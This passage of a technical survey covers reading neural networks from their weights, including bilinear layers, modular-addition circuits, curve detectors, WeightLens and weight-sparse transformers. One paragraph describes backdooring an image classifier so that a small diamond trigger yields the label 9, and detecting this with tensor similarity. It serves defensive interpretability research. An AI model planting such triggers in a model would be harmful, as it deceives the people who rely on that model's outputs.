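The expansion also removes two complications from earlier sections. Swapping W and V leaves the symmetric Q unchanged, so it no longer matters which factor we call the gate. The expansion also doesn't refer to hidden units, so we can rewrite the inputs and outputs in terms of any features we like.

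However, the full table is long. A bilinear layer with 768 inputs, 2,048 hidden units and 768 outputs has 4.7 million weights, but its tensor has about 227 million distinct coefficients, so the tensor does worse than the weights on the third test for a reading. It becomes useful only if we can pick a few output directions that matter and each of them needs only a few eigenvectors.

### Reading an image classifier

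Pearce and colleagues found that small image classifiers with one bilinear layer met both conditions. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). They took one output direction for each class from the classifier's last matrix, so the analysis needed no data.

In one MNIST model, each digit had 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction were large enough to matter. The strongest positive eigenvectors resembled whole digits or characteristic strokes. For the digit 5, the first two responded to the horizontal top stroke in different positions and the next two to the bottom curve. Negative eigenvectors responded to features that counted against a digit, such as an upward curve where a 5 should have its top stroke. In the clothing model, the eigenvectors mostly detected edges, such as those around the gap between trouser legs.

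The top eigenvectors of models trained from different random starting points had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. That is much higher than the figure of about 0.5 for VPD's parts, although a digit classifier is a far easier case than a language model. In an earlier paper by Pearce and colleagues, discarding all but ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent.

The sum of squares can also explain individual predictions. One badly drawn 5 matched the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The model still classified it correctly, because the negative eigenvectors reduced the scores for 6 and 8 much more than the score for 5.

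These clean patterns depend partly on training. Without regularization, the eigenvectors contained large values for pixels near the edge of the image, which are almost always blank. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of these artefacts. The artefacts are useful, though, because they let us spot a form of overfitting by looking at the weights.

Pearce and colleagues used the overfitting to test whether the eigenvectors affect the model's behaviour. They calculated a faint pattern that, when added to any image, should activate one eigenvector for the digit 3 but none of the other leading eigenvectors. They did this without running the model or training anything. Such patterns lowered accuracy much more than scrambled versions of the same patterns did, and pushed the model towards the chosen digit. In the unregularized model, changing only the edge pixels was enough. (Here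 they did use some data, to find pixels that were active in under 1 percent of images.)

Their most direct test used a public interpretability challenge whose answer was already known. Contestants had to find the rule someone had used to label MNIST images "true" or "false". The label was "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. An earlier solution relied on several methods, the original data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was far larger than the others, and its eigenvector showed the target picture.

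This result is impressive, but the task suits the method unusually well. A squared term (e·x)² is large when the input matches either e or −e, which is almost the labelling rule. The method also doesn't work on the challenge's original network, which isn't bilinear.

The model needed biases to learn this rule properly. With biases, a unit computes

(w·x + b)(v·x + c) = (w·x)(v·x) + c(w·x) + b(v·x) + bc

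so it has a linear part and a constant as well as a quadratic part. Without them, a bilinear layer gives the same output for x and −x, and it can't set a fixed threshold for how similar is similar enough.

### A negation circuit in a language model

In a deeper network, we don't know in advance which output directions of a middle layer matter. Pearce and colleagues got them from sparse autoencoders, which are wide layers trained to rewrite each of a network's activations as a sum of a few directions. They still computed the interactions between those directions from the weights, but they needed data to find the directions.

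Their main example is from a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on short, simple stories. One output feature in layer 4 is active on words such as "not" and "never", and makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. In its interaction matrix, features for negation interact strongly with features that predict words like "bad", while neither kind has much effect alone. The layer therefore computes the output feature as an AND of "there is a negation" and "a negative word would come next".

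Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, following the same pattern as the 1/2 and −1/2 in the x₁x₂ example. A sentiment feature without a negation activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding the negation strengthens the positive contribution.

Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, and two eigenvectors capture only part of it. The eigenvectors' combined value has a correlation of 0.76 with the feature's strength when the feature is active, which corresponds to 58 percent of the variance. But two eigenvectors also gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features in three transformers with up to 335 million parameters, again counting only inputs on which the feature was active.

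The result depended heavily on the dictionary of features. When the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for 16 times as many steps, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error hardly changed and the layer's weights stayed the same. So whether a bilinear layer looks simple depends on choosing the right output directions, and here those directions came only from training on data.

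Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular, whichever output direction is chosen, so they cannot match all of the network's features if those features are not perpendicular. Suppose a layer adds the squares of two feature detectors, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The eigenvectors of the sum point along d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, so neither eigenvector matches a feature. Pearce and colleagues expect this to be a problem when many eigenvectors matter at once, and suggest looking for sparse, non-perpendicular directions in the tensor instead.

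### What does it cost?

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared MLP types in transformers with equal numbers of parameters. Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison for gated layers on the short stories, once with equal amounts of training data and once with equal training time. The table shows the loss (lower is better). Losses can be compared only within a column, because the columns are for different models and data.

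| MLP type | Web text | Stories, equal data | Stories, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | – | – |
| GELU | 1.679 | – | – |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 1.337 | 1.337 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 1.332 | 1.337 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 1.321 | 1.336 |

Bilinear layers did better than ReLU and GELU and slightly worse than SwiGLU. In the second experiment, SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6 percent less data, but each step took longer, so the advantage disappeared at equal training time. Most of the benefit of a gated layer seems to come from the multiplication rather than the activation function. Shazeer offers no explanation for why gated layers work so well. The models tested were small by current standards, and the gap could grow or shrink with scale.

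### Many layers

A second bilinear layer multiplies the quadratic outputs of the first, so the result has degree four. L layers give a polynomial of degree up to 2ᴸ. The outputs still have an exact algebraic form, but with 256 inputs and three layers, each is a polynomial of degree eight with about 5 × 10¹⁴ possible coefficients, although the layers have only some 400,000 weights.

Pearce and colleagues first tried to decompose deep networks one layer at a time, starting from the output. Each eigenvector of the last layer becomes an output direction for the layer before it, and each of those directions has its own set of eigenvectors. In a two-layer digit classifier of width 300, this produces 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit. Usually only one positive and one negative eigenvector in the second layer were prominent, so the main branches were still readable. For the digit 6, the positive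 branch responded to sharp strokes specific to a 6, and part of the negative branch responded to vague 6-like shapes. The researchers suggest that this negative response helps the model reject other digits that look like a 6. They consider the method unlikely to be useful for realistic models, because the number of branches grows exponentially with depth.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, found a way to simplify all layers together without writing out the polynomial. Their algorithm first goes from input to output, rewriting each layer in terms of perpendicular directions of equal length and passing the remainder on to the next layer, which leaves the network's function unchanged. It then goes back from output to input to calculate how much each direction between two layers contributes to the whole network, and finally removes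 the directions that contribute least.

They tested this on a three-layer model trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. SVHN is much harder than MNIST, and a linear model gets only 23 percent right. The algorithm could remove about 70 percent of the model's dimensions without losing accuracy. Separate SVDs of the layers had not revealed this structure, giving estimates of between 83 and 229 effective dimensions at each connection, compared with between 2 and 13 for the joint method.

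The first two layers of the simplified model were also surprisingly linear, with about 90 percent of their total weight on products of an input with the constant 1. This let Dooms and colleagues trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the image, where they looked like digits. But it also made the three-layer network behave much like a network with one bilinear layer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about circuits that combine several nonlinear steps, which the researchers expect to be harder to interpret. Accuracy was one to two percentage points below that of ReLU networks. At three layers, it was 85.4 percent, compared with 87.3 percent for the ReLU network.

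The algorithm's running time grows with the fourth power of a layer's width, and its memory with the third power. At a width of 4,096, a single tensor has 69 billion entries, so the method would need changes to work on a large language model. The method also measures importance by coefficient size, so, like an SVD, it doesn't account for how strongly each direction appears in real inputs.

### Transformers made of products

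Bilinear MLPs remove only one of a transformer's nonlinearities. Sharkey extended the attention-only framework of Elhage and colleagues to a one-layer transformer with a bilinear MLP. In the expanded formula, each of a unit's two factors can receive a token directly or through an attention head, so 12 heads give 13 × 13 = 169 combinations. The formula holds only for fixed attention patterns, because softmax is not a polynomial.

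*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses bilinear attention, which replaces the softmax with the entry-by-entry product of two sets of attention scores. Each score has degree two in the token vectors, so multiplying two scores and applying the result to another vector gives a polynomial of degree five. The layer can therefore be analyzed without holding the attention pattern fixed.

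They use this to compare whole networks from their weights. Tensor similarity is the cosine of the angle between two networks' tensors, calculated layer by layer without writing the tensors out. It is 1 only if the networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. For example, swapping the rows of W and V turns x₁x₂ into x₂x₁, which is the same function, so the tensor similarity is 1 even though comparing the matrices directly gives 0.

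In one experiment, researchers backdoored an SVHN classifier by training it to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on ordinary images didn't reveal the change, but tensor similarity did, and it identified 9 as the affected class. This is an advantage over sampling, since nobody had to guess what the trigger looked like. However, the method needs an earlier version of the network for comparison, and the score doesn't describe the trigger. Scores below 1 also depend on an assumption about inputs. The standard version assumes normally distributed inputs, which gives x₁² and x₂² a similarity of 1/3, while comparing their coefficients directly gives 0.

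Their language experiment used a transformer with only two attention layers. Larger models of this kind can at least be trained. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained language models with about 500 million parameters and found that the version with bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention needed about 4 percent more data to reach the same loss, almost all of it because of the attention. Riggs estimates that the true difference is somewhere between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better, because the bilinear version had more parameters and had done much worse in smaller models. The models also weren't entirely polynomial, since they normalized some of the vectors used in attention.

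Riggs tested only how well such a model performs, not whether anyone can read it. In the comments on the post, Riggs agrees that expanding the model term by term would fail because the number of terms grows exponentially. *Compositionality*, in the title of the SVHN paper, refers to the hope of avoiding this by keeping the layers separate and simplifying how they fit together. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, develop a general theory of this, in which a good explanation restructures a model into simpler parts without changing its function. But there is still little evidence. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, counts only three substantive works on interpretability and ranks it among the least developed uses of tensors in language models.

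### Does this help with existing models?

Most existing models use SwiGLU or a similar layer, and we can't ignore the Swish when we read their weights. Ignoring it is a good approximation only when the gate's input is large and positive, because Swish is then close to the identity. For example, if the gate's input is v·x = −3 and the other projection is w·x = 2, a SwiGLU unit outputs −0.28 and a bilinear unit outputs −6.

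Pearce and colleagues instead removed the Swish from a trained model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. They used the gate formula sigmoid(τz) from earlier and gradually lowered τ from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of further training. At τ = 0 the sigmoid is always 1/2, so Swish(z) becomes z/2 and the layer is bilinear. They then trained the model on another 280 million tokens. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had received the same training but kept its Swish, and the gap was still shrinking.

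That is small compared with the three trillion tokens of TinyLlama's original training. But the procedure relies on the second input matrix. A standard GELU layer has only one, so the same change would make it linear.

The converted model may also use different mechanisms from the original even if its loss is similar, particularly on rare inputs that contribute little to the loss. Someone who just wants a readable model could use it in place of the original. But before using it to explain the original, they would have to show that the conversion preserved the mechanism in question, and no exact weight-based comparison like tensor similarity is available for a SwiGLU model.

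## Which mechanisms have been read through a nonlinearity from weights?

Most networks keep their elementwise nonlinearities, and there is no general method for reading such networks from their weights alone. But researchers have explained some individual mechanisms in them largely from weights. The most complete explanation is of a small transformer that adds two numbers.

### Modular addition

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyses one-layer transformers trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and return the remainder after dividing by 59, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Attention in these models gives each number's vector a fixed weight of one half, which leaves the layer of 512 ReLU units as the only nonlinear step.

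Earlier work had found most of the algorithm by running such models. For each of a few frequencies, the model places the numbers around a circle. With a frequency of 12, each number is 12/59 of a full circle past the previous one, so 59 steps lead back to the start. If the number a is at angle ka, adding a and b means adding their angles, and the correct answer is at angle k(a + b).

Attention averages the points for a and b to get their midpoint. From the centre of the circle, this midpoint lies in the direction s = k(a + b)/2 or exactly opposite, at a distance of |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. The MLP has to turn the direction s into 2s. Zhong and colleagues had tried every possible input in 2023 and confirmed that it does, but that didn't explain how.

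No linear map can double an angle, because a linear map sends opposite points to opposite points, while doubling sends them to the same point (twice 180 degrees is a full turn). So the doubling must come from the even part of the ReLU, which the weight product does not determine.

Yip and colleagues multiplied out the matrices on each side of the ReLU and rewrote the results as waves. For most units, a single frequency accounts for over 96 percent of the variance in the preactivation and over 98 percent of the variance in the output weights. Each unit has a preferred direction α. Its preactivation is proportional to cos(s − α), so it is largest when the midpoint lies in that direction. Its output weight for a candidate answer c is proportional to cos(kc − 2α), so the unit mainly raises the scores of answers whose angle kc is near 2α.

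Five evenly spaced units are enough to show how this works. We can picture each unit's effect as an arrow at angle 2α whose length is the unit's output, ReLU(cos(s − α)).

| Preferred direction α | Arrow points at | Length when s = 0° | Length when s = 36° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 72° | 144° | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 144° | 288° | 0 | 0 |
| 216° | 72° | 0 | 0 |
| 288° | 216° | 0.31 | 0 |
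| **Sum of arrows** | | **0.50 at 0°** | **0.50 at 72°** |

Three units are on in one case and two in the other, but both sums point exactly at 2s. For other values of s, the sum has a length between 0.50 and 0.59 and points within two degrees of 2s.

The trained model has four frequencies, with more than a hundred units for each on average. With that many units, the sum is close to an integral over all preferred directions:

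∫ ReLU(cos(s − α)) · cos(kc − 2α) dα = ⅔ cos(kc − 2s)

To see why, measure each preferred direction from s instead of from zero, by writing α = s + θ. The integral becomes

∫ ReLU(cos θ) · cos(kc − 2s − 2θ) dθ

and the input no longer appears inside the ReLU. Whatever a and b are, the units within 90 degrees of s are on and the rest are off. A different input only rotates the active half of the circle, so we don't have to go through the activation patterns one by one. Splitting the second cosine leaves cos(kc − 2s) times the integral of ReLU(cos θ)·cos 2θ, which is ⅔. Since 2s = k(a + b), the score is highest when c is the correct answer.

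### How good is the explanation?

The layer thus does numerical integration, approximating the area under a curve with a sum of rectangles. Each unit is one rectangle. The curve's value at the unit's preferred direction gives the height, and the size of the unit's weights gives the width.

This lets Yip and colleagues bound the error without running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. They consider the even part of the ReLU and use the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how far the curve can be from the top of each rectangle. Adding up these limits, plus an allowance for output directions that are not exactly twice the preferred ones, gives an error bound that holds for every a, b and c. The time needed to calculate the bound grows with the number of units, but not with the number of units times the number of inputs.

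The bound is 48 to 70 percent of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. That is better than the 100 percent error from assuming the layer outputs nothing, but far above the actual error of 3 to 5 percent. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and the resulting errors partly cancel. The researchers know of no efficient way to account for this cancellation. They also have no bound for the complete model, because their calculation neglects some small terms.

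The formula predicts almost no signal when a and b lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre of the circle. The signal weakens much less in the trained model. A formula for the scores that ignores the midpoint's distance from the centre explains 98 percent of their variance, compared with 86 percent for one that includes it. The weakening is milder because most units also contain a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which supports the correct answer when a and b are opposite. This correction passes through the odd part of the ReLU, z/2, so it appears in this network's weight product, although the main computation does not.

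To check that the model was not a special case, the researchers trained 151 models from different random starting points. The input and output frequencies matched for every unit in 100 of them. These models had 358 model-frequency pairs, and the integral was a close approximation in 82 percent of them. The median bound for those was about 47 percent of the integral's average size.

The calculation needs no sampled inputs or assumed distribution, and it replaces hundreds of separate conditions with one formula. But Yip and colleagues already knew that the task was cyclic, so they knew to rewrite the weights as waves, and they also knew which algorithm to look for.

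They also say the method could work elsewhere only if the units can be arranged along a line or curve so that neighbouring units behave almost alike, and if each unit's weight is roughly proportional to the gap between its neighbours. Nobody has shown that units in language models form such families. Even in this case, the researchers describe the work as highly labour-intensive and say it would need to be automated to be practical.

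### Curve detectors in an image classifier

The image classifier InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues explain from the weights how the network builds these neurons out of detectors for lines and edges. They then used this explanation to set the weights of a new network by hand. Its curve neurons responded to synthetic curves much like InceptionV1's, across a range of sizes and orientations. This is a demanding test of the explanation, because a vague or mistaken one would be hard to turn into a working copy.

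The weights between two hidden neurons mean little until we know what the neurons detect. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where one first has to name the variables. They work out what a neuron detects mainly through feature visualization, which generates an image that strongly activates it. An earlier article in the same series, *Curve Detectors* (2020), also tested curve neurons on synthetic curves and ordinary images, so the researchers knew what these neurons did before they explained how the network builds them.

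To connect neurons in layers that are not adjacent, Voss and colleagues usually multiply the weight matrices and either ignore the ReLU between them or replace it with the nearest linear function. They call the results expanded weights, which can show patterns that are not visible in the weights of a single layer. For example, one neuron takes its strongest inputs from neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights show that these inputs together detect an absence of colour in the centre of the image patch.

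The same shortcut fails for boundary detectors, which respond where fine texture meets a smooth area. Each detector combines two kinds of neurons. One kind responds to texture on the left and smoothness on the right, for example, and the other responds to the reverse. A texture neuron in an earlier layer excites one kind and inhibits the other. Multiplying the weights together makes these two effects cancel, so texture appears to have no influence on the boundary detector. The absolute-value network described earlier gave the same wrong answer of zero, but here the problem occurs in a trained model.

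Voss and colleagues suggest three ways to catch such cases: calculating the largest slope that one neuron can have with respect to another, looking at the slope for a particular image, or sorting the slopes from many images into typical cases. The last two require inputs. The researchers look mostly at the largest weights and say they don't know how much the many small ones contribute.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found additional curve detectors that do not correspond to individual neurons, including ones for orientations missing from the known family.

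### Classifying gated neurons

Reading curve circuits took detailed work on a single network. Gerstner and Schütze compare weight directions, which takes much less work and applies to any model with SwiGLU or similar layers. They sort neurons into six classes by which of a neuron's signal, gate and output weights (w, v and p) are nearly parallel and which are nearly perpendicular. A depletion neuron, for example, removes the direction of its gate vector from the residual stream.

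Suppose all three vectors lie along one direction d, with p pointing along −d. If the input contains an amount m of d, the neuron subtracts a multiple of m·Swish(m) from that amount. At m = 2 this product is 3.5, so the neuron reduces the amount of d. At m = −1 the product is still positive, at 0.27, so the neuron makes an already negative amount more negative instead of removing it. The class name therefore describes what the neuron does when its gate is open.

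Shabalin and Piotrowski derive another simple description of strongly active neurons. Such a neuron is nearly bilinear, so its output is close to a difference of two squares. It responds mainly to the direction w + v if its activation is positive and to w − v if it is negative. They therefore treat each neuron as two detectors with opposite outputs.

Both descriptions come from the weights, without data or training. They cover every neuron because they contain so little detail about each one. We can't tell from the cosines between a neuron's vectors whether d represents French text or closing brackets, or when the gate opens.

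### Transcoders and WeightLens

The units of a transcoder, the wide layer trained to imitate an MLP, are called features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. Suppose a feature in an early layer has decoder vector d, and a feature in a later layer has encoder vector e. The early feature's direct contribution to the later one on a given token is

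(activation of the early feature) × (d·e)

The weights fix the product d·e, and only the early feature's activation depends on the input. If d·e is 0.5 and the activation is 3, the early feature adds 1.5 to the later feature's preactivation.

This separation also holds for ordinary neurons, since neurons in different layers have fixed products of the same kind. But a transcoder feature usually has a clearer meaning than a neuron, so its connections are easier to interpret. The formula covers only the direct route through the residual stream. For routes through other layers, the calculation freezes those layers' nonlinearities at one input, so it has the drawbacks of any frozen-gate linearization.

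Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use the fixed products in a method called WeightLens, which describes features without searching a dataset for examples. It works through the layers in order:

1. **Compare the feature with the vocabulary.** Multiply its encoder vector by every token's embedding, and keep tokens whose products are far larger than the rest. Multiplying its decoder vector by the unembedding matrix similarly gives the tokens that the feature promotes.
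2. **Trace connections to earlier features.** Find the earlier features with unusually large products d·e, and add the tokens from their descriptions to the list.
3. **Test the tokens.** Run the model on the listed tokens, and keep only those that activate the feature.

The last step is necessary because many large products are accidental or matter only in some contexts. So WeightLens still runs the network, but only on inputs selected using the weights.

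WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8 percent of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers used a language model to help evaluate about 250 features per layer, and compared the results with descriptions based on text that strongly activates each feature. WeightLens generally did better on clarity, meaning that the evaluating model could use its descriptions to write text that activated the feature. It did worse on purity, because many features also responded to text that the descriptions did not mention. Neither method's descriptions were good at predicting how changing a feature would affect the model's output.

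In Gemma and Llama, WeightLens works best in early layers, worst in the middle layers and somewhat better again in later ones. The low point in Gemma is layer 12, where most features respond to specific patterns in the context. By layer 21, many features link a word to its usual continuation, such as "apologize" to "for". GPT-2 has no such dip. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how the newer models encode word positions, which adds further nonlinearities. Features without a WeightLens description also tend to have poor descriptions from example text, so some may be hard to describe by any method.

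A description of the transcoder may not apply to the original layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared features with neurons in 13 transcoders. In late layers, features that closely match a single neuron account for a large share of activity, often more than half. These features reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different starting point, and their local slopes match those of the original MLP. The other features vary more between training runs and do not match the MLP's slopes, although many respond to recognisable concepts. A weight-based description of one of these other features may be correct for the transcoder but tell us little about how the MLP works.

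### Weight-sparse transformers

Another way to get simpler connections is to train the model itself with most of its weights forced to zero. Gao and colleagues did this in 2025 with a transformer for Python code, setting about 99 percent of its weights to zero. The remaining weights formed small circuits that people could read.

Sparsity makes the gates easier to understand, though it doesn't remove them. If a unit has 1,000 possible inputs and 99 percent of its weights are zero, only ten inputs can affect its gate. If each input is either present or absent, ten inputs have 1,024 possible combinations, which is few enough to list, while 1,000 inputs have about 10³⁰¹.

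Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights in weight-sparse transformers have a describable role. They set one MLP weight to zero, ran the model on text and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs that tried to specify those places, such as "the current token is one of these numbers". The researchers scored each program by restoring the weight only where the program applied and, separately, only where it did not. A program counted as good if the first test recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance, the second recovered at most 25 percent, and the program applied to no more than half of all positions.

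The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

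The two short-story models have the same architecture, which makes them the fairest comparison, and the sparse one has about six times as many reliably describable weights. Among the weights with the largest effect on the sparse models' predictions, roughly a quarter passed. (The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 percent for the sparse models, a range that does not match the table.)

Most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models. A passing program also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim chose this narrower goal because it can be tested. They study individual weights, but every step relies on running the model on text. Their experiment is evidence that sparse weights have simple roles, but it doesn't provide a way to find those roles from the weights.

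### Giving the weights to a language model

A language model might be able to read the weights of a dense network even if people can't. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several small image classifiers as plain text. The classifiers had ReLU units and about 125,000 parameters. Claude had to say what the classifiers had been trained on, without running them or using any tools.

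Claude correctly separated the outputs for the four vehicle classes from those for the six animal classes in the output weights of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. When Ahmed changed the order of the classes, Claude still found this split but gave every class the wrong name, evidently because it remembered the usual order. It also named CIFAR-10 as its best guess after Ahmed had scrambled the weights, and it mistook a highly accurate classifier of satellite images for one trained on animal photographs.

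Claude reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the middle ones. Reading an output weight doesn't require knowing any gates, but tracing an image through the middle layers does. Ahmed found no sign that Claude had done such tracing, though most of the tests were single runs.

Takehi and colleagues had reported more success with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could name the game that a small network had learned to play. Their prompt included what each input channel represented, such as obstacles or targets. Ahmed did not test Astra, so the two results do not contradict each other.

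### What the readable cases have in common

Anyone reading the weights of any network with an elementwise nonlinearity has to deal with the gates somehow, and the cases differ mainly in how this is done.

| Mechanism | Used besides the weights | Treatment of the gates |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | knowledge of the task and algorithm | averaged over a family of units |
| Curve detectors | images that activate each neuron | often ignored or made linear |
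| Classes of gated neurons | nothing | left open |
| WeightLens descriptions | transcoder trained on text, test runs on tokens | single tokens tested one by one |
| Weights in sparse transformers | runs on text, language model | described by a short program |

Knowing the task helped most in making the weights readable. The modular-addition weights show no obvious pattern until they are rewritten as waves, an approach suggested by the cyclic nature of the task. Reading the curve circuits depended on knowing that certain neurons detect lines and curves. For most units in a language model, there is no comparable hint about which coordinates to use.

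A gate is also easier to read from weights when few things can affect it. In the addition model, a unit's preactivation depends almost entirely on where one midpoint lies. WeightLens works for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, and fails for features that depend on context. Weight-sparse training directly limits the number of inputs to each gate. In a dense language model, thousands of nonzero weights feed each gate, and many of the features they carry can be present at once.

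Symmetry among units is rarer but more powerful. The units in the addition model are rotated copies of one another, so a change of variable handles all their gates together. Curve detectors are also rotated copies, so an explanation of one largely carries over to the others, but each still has to be explained through its own ReLUs. The addition model is the only case where symmetry makes it unnecessary to know which units are on.

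Researchers chose these networks because they expected to be able to read them, so the networks are not a random sample. In the two most detailed cases, modular addition and curve detection, they knew what the units did before they worked out how the units did it. These cases are therefore better evidence that weights can explain known behaviour than that they can reveal unknown behaviour.
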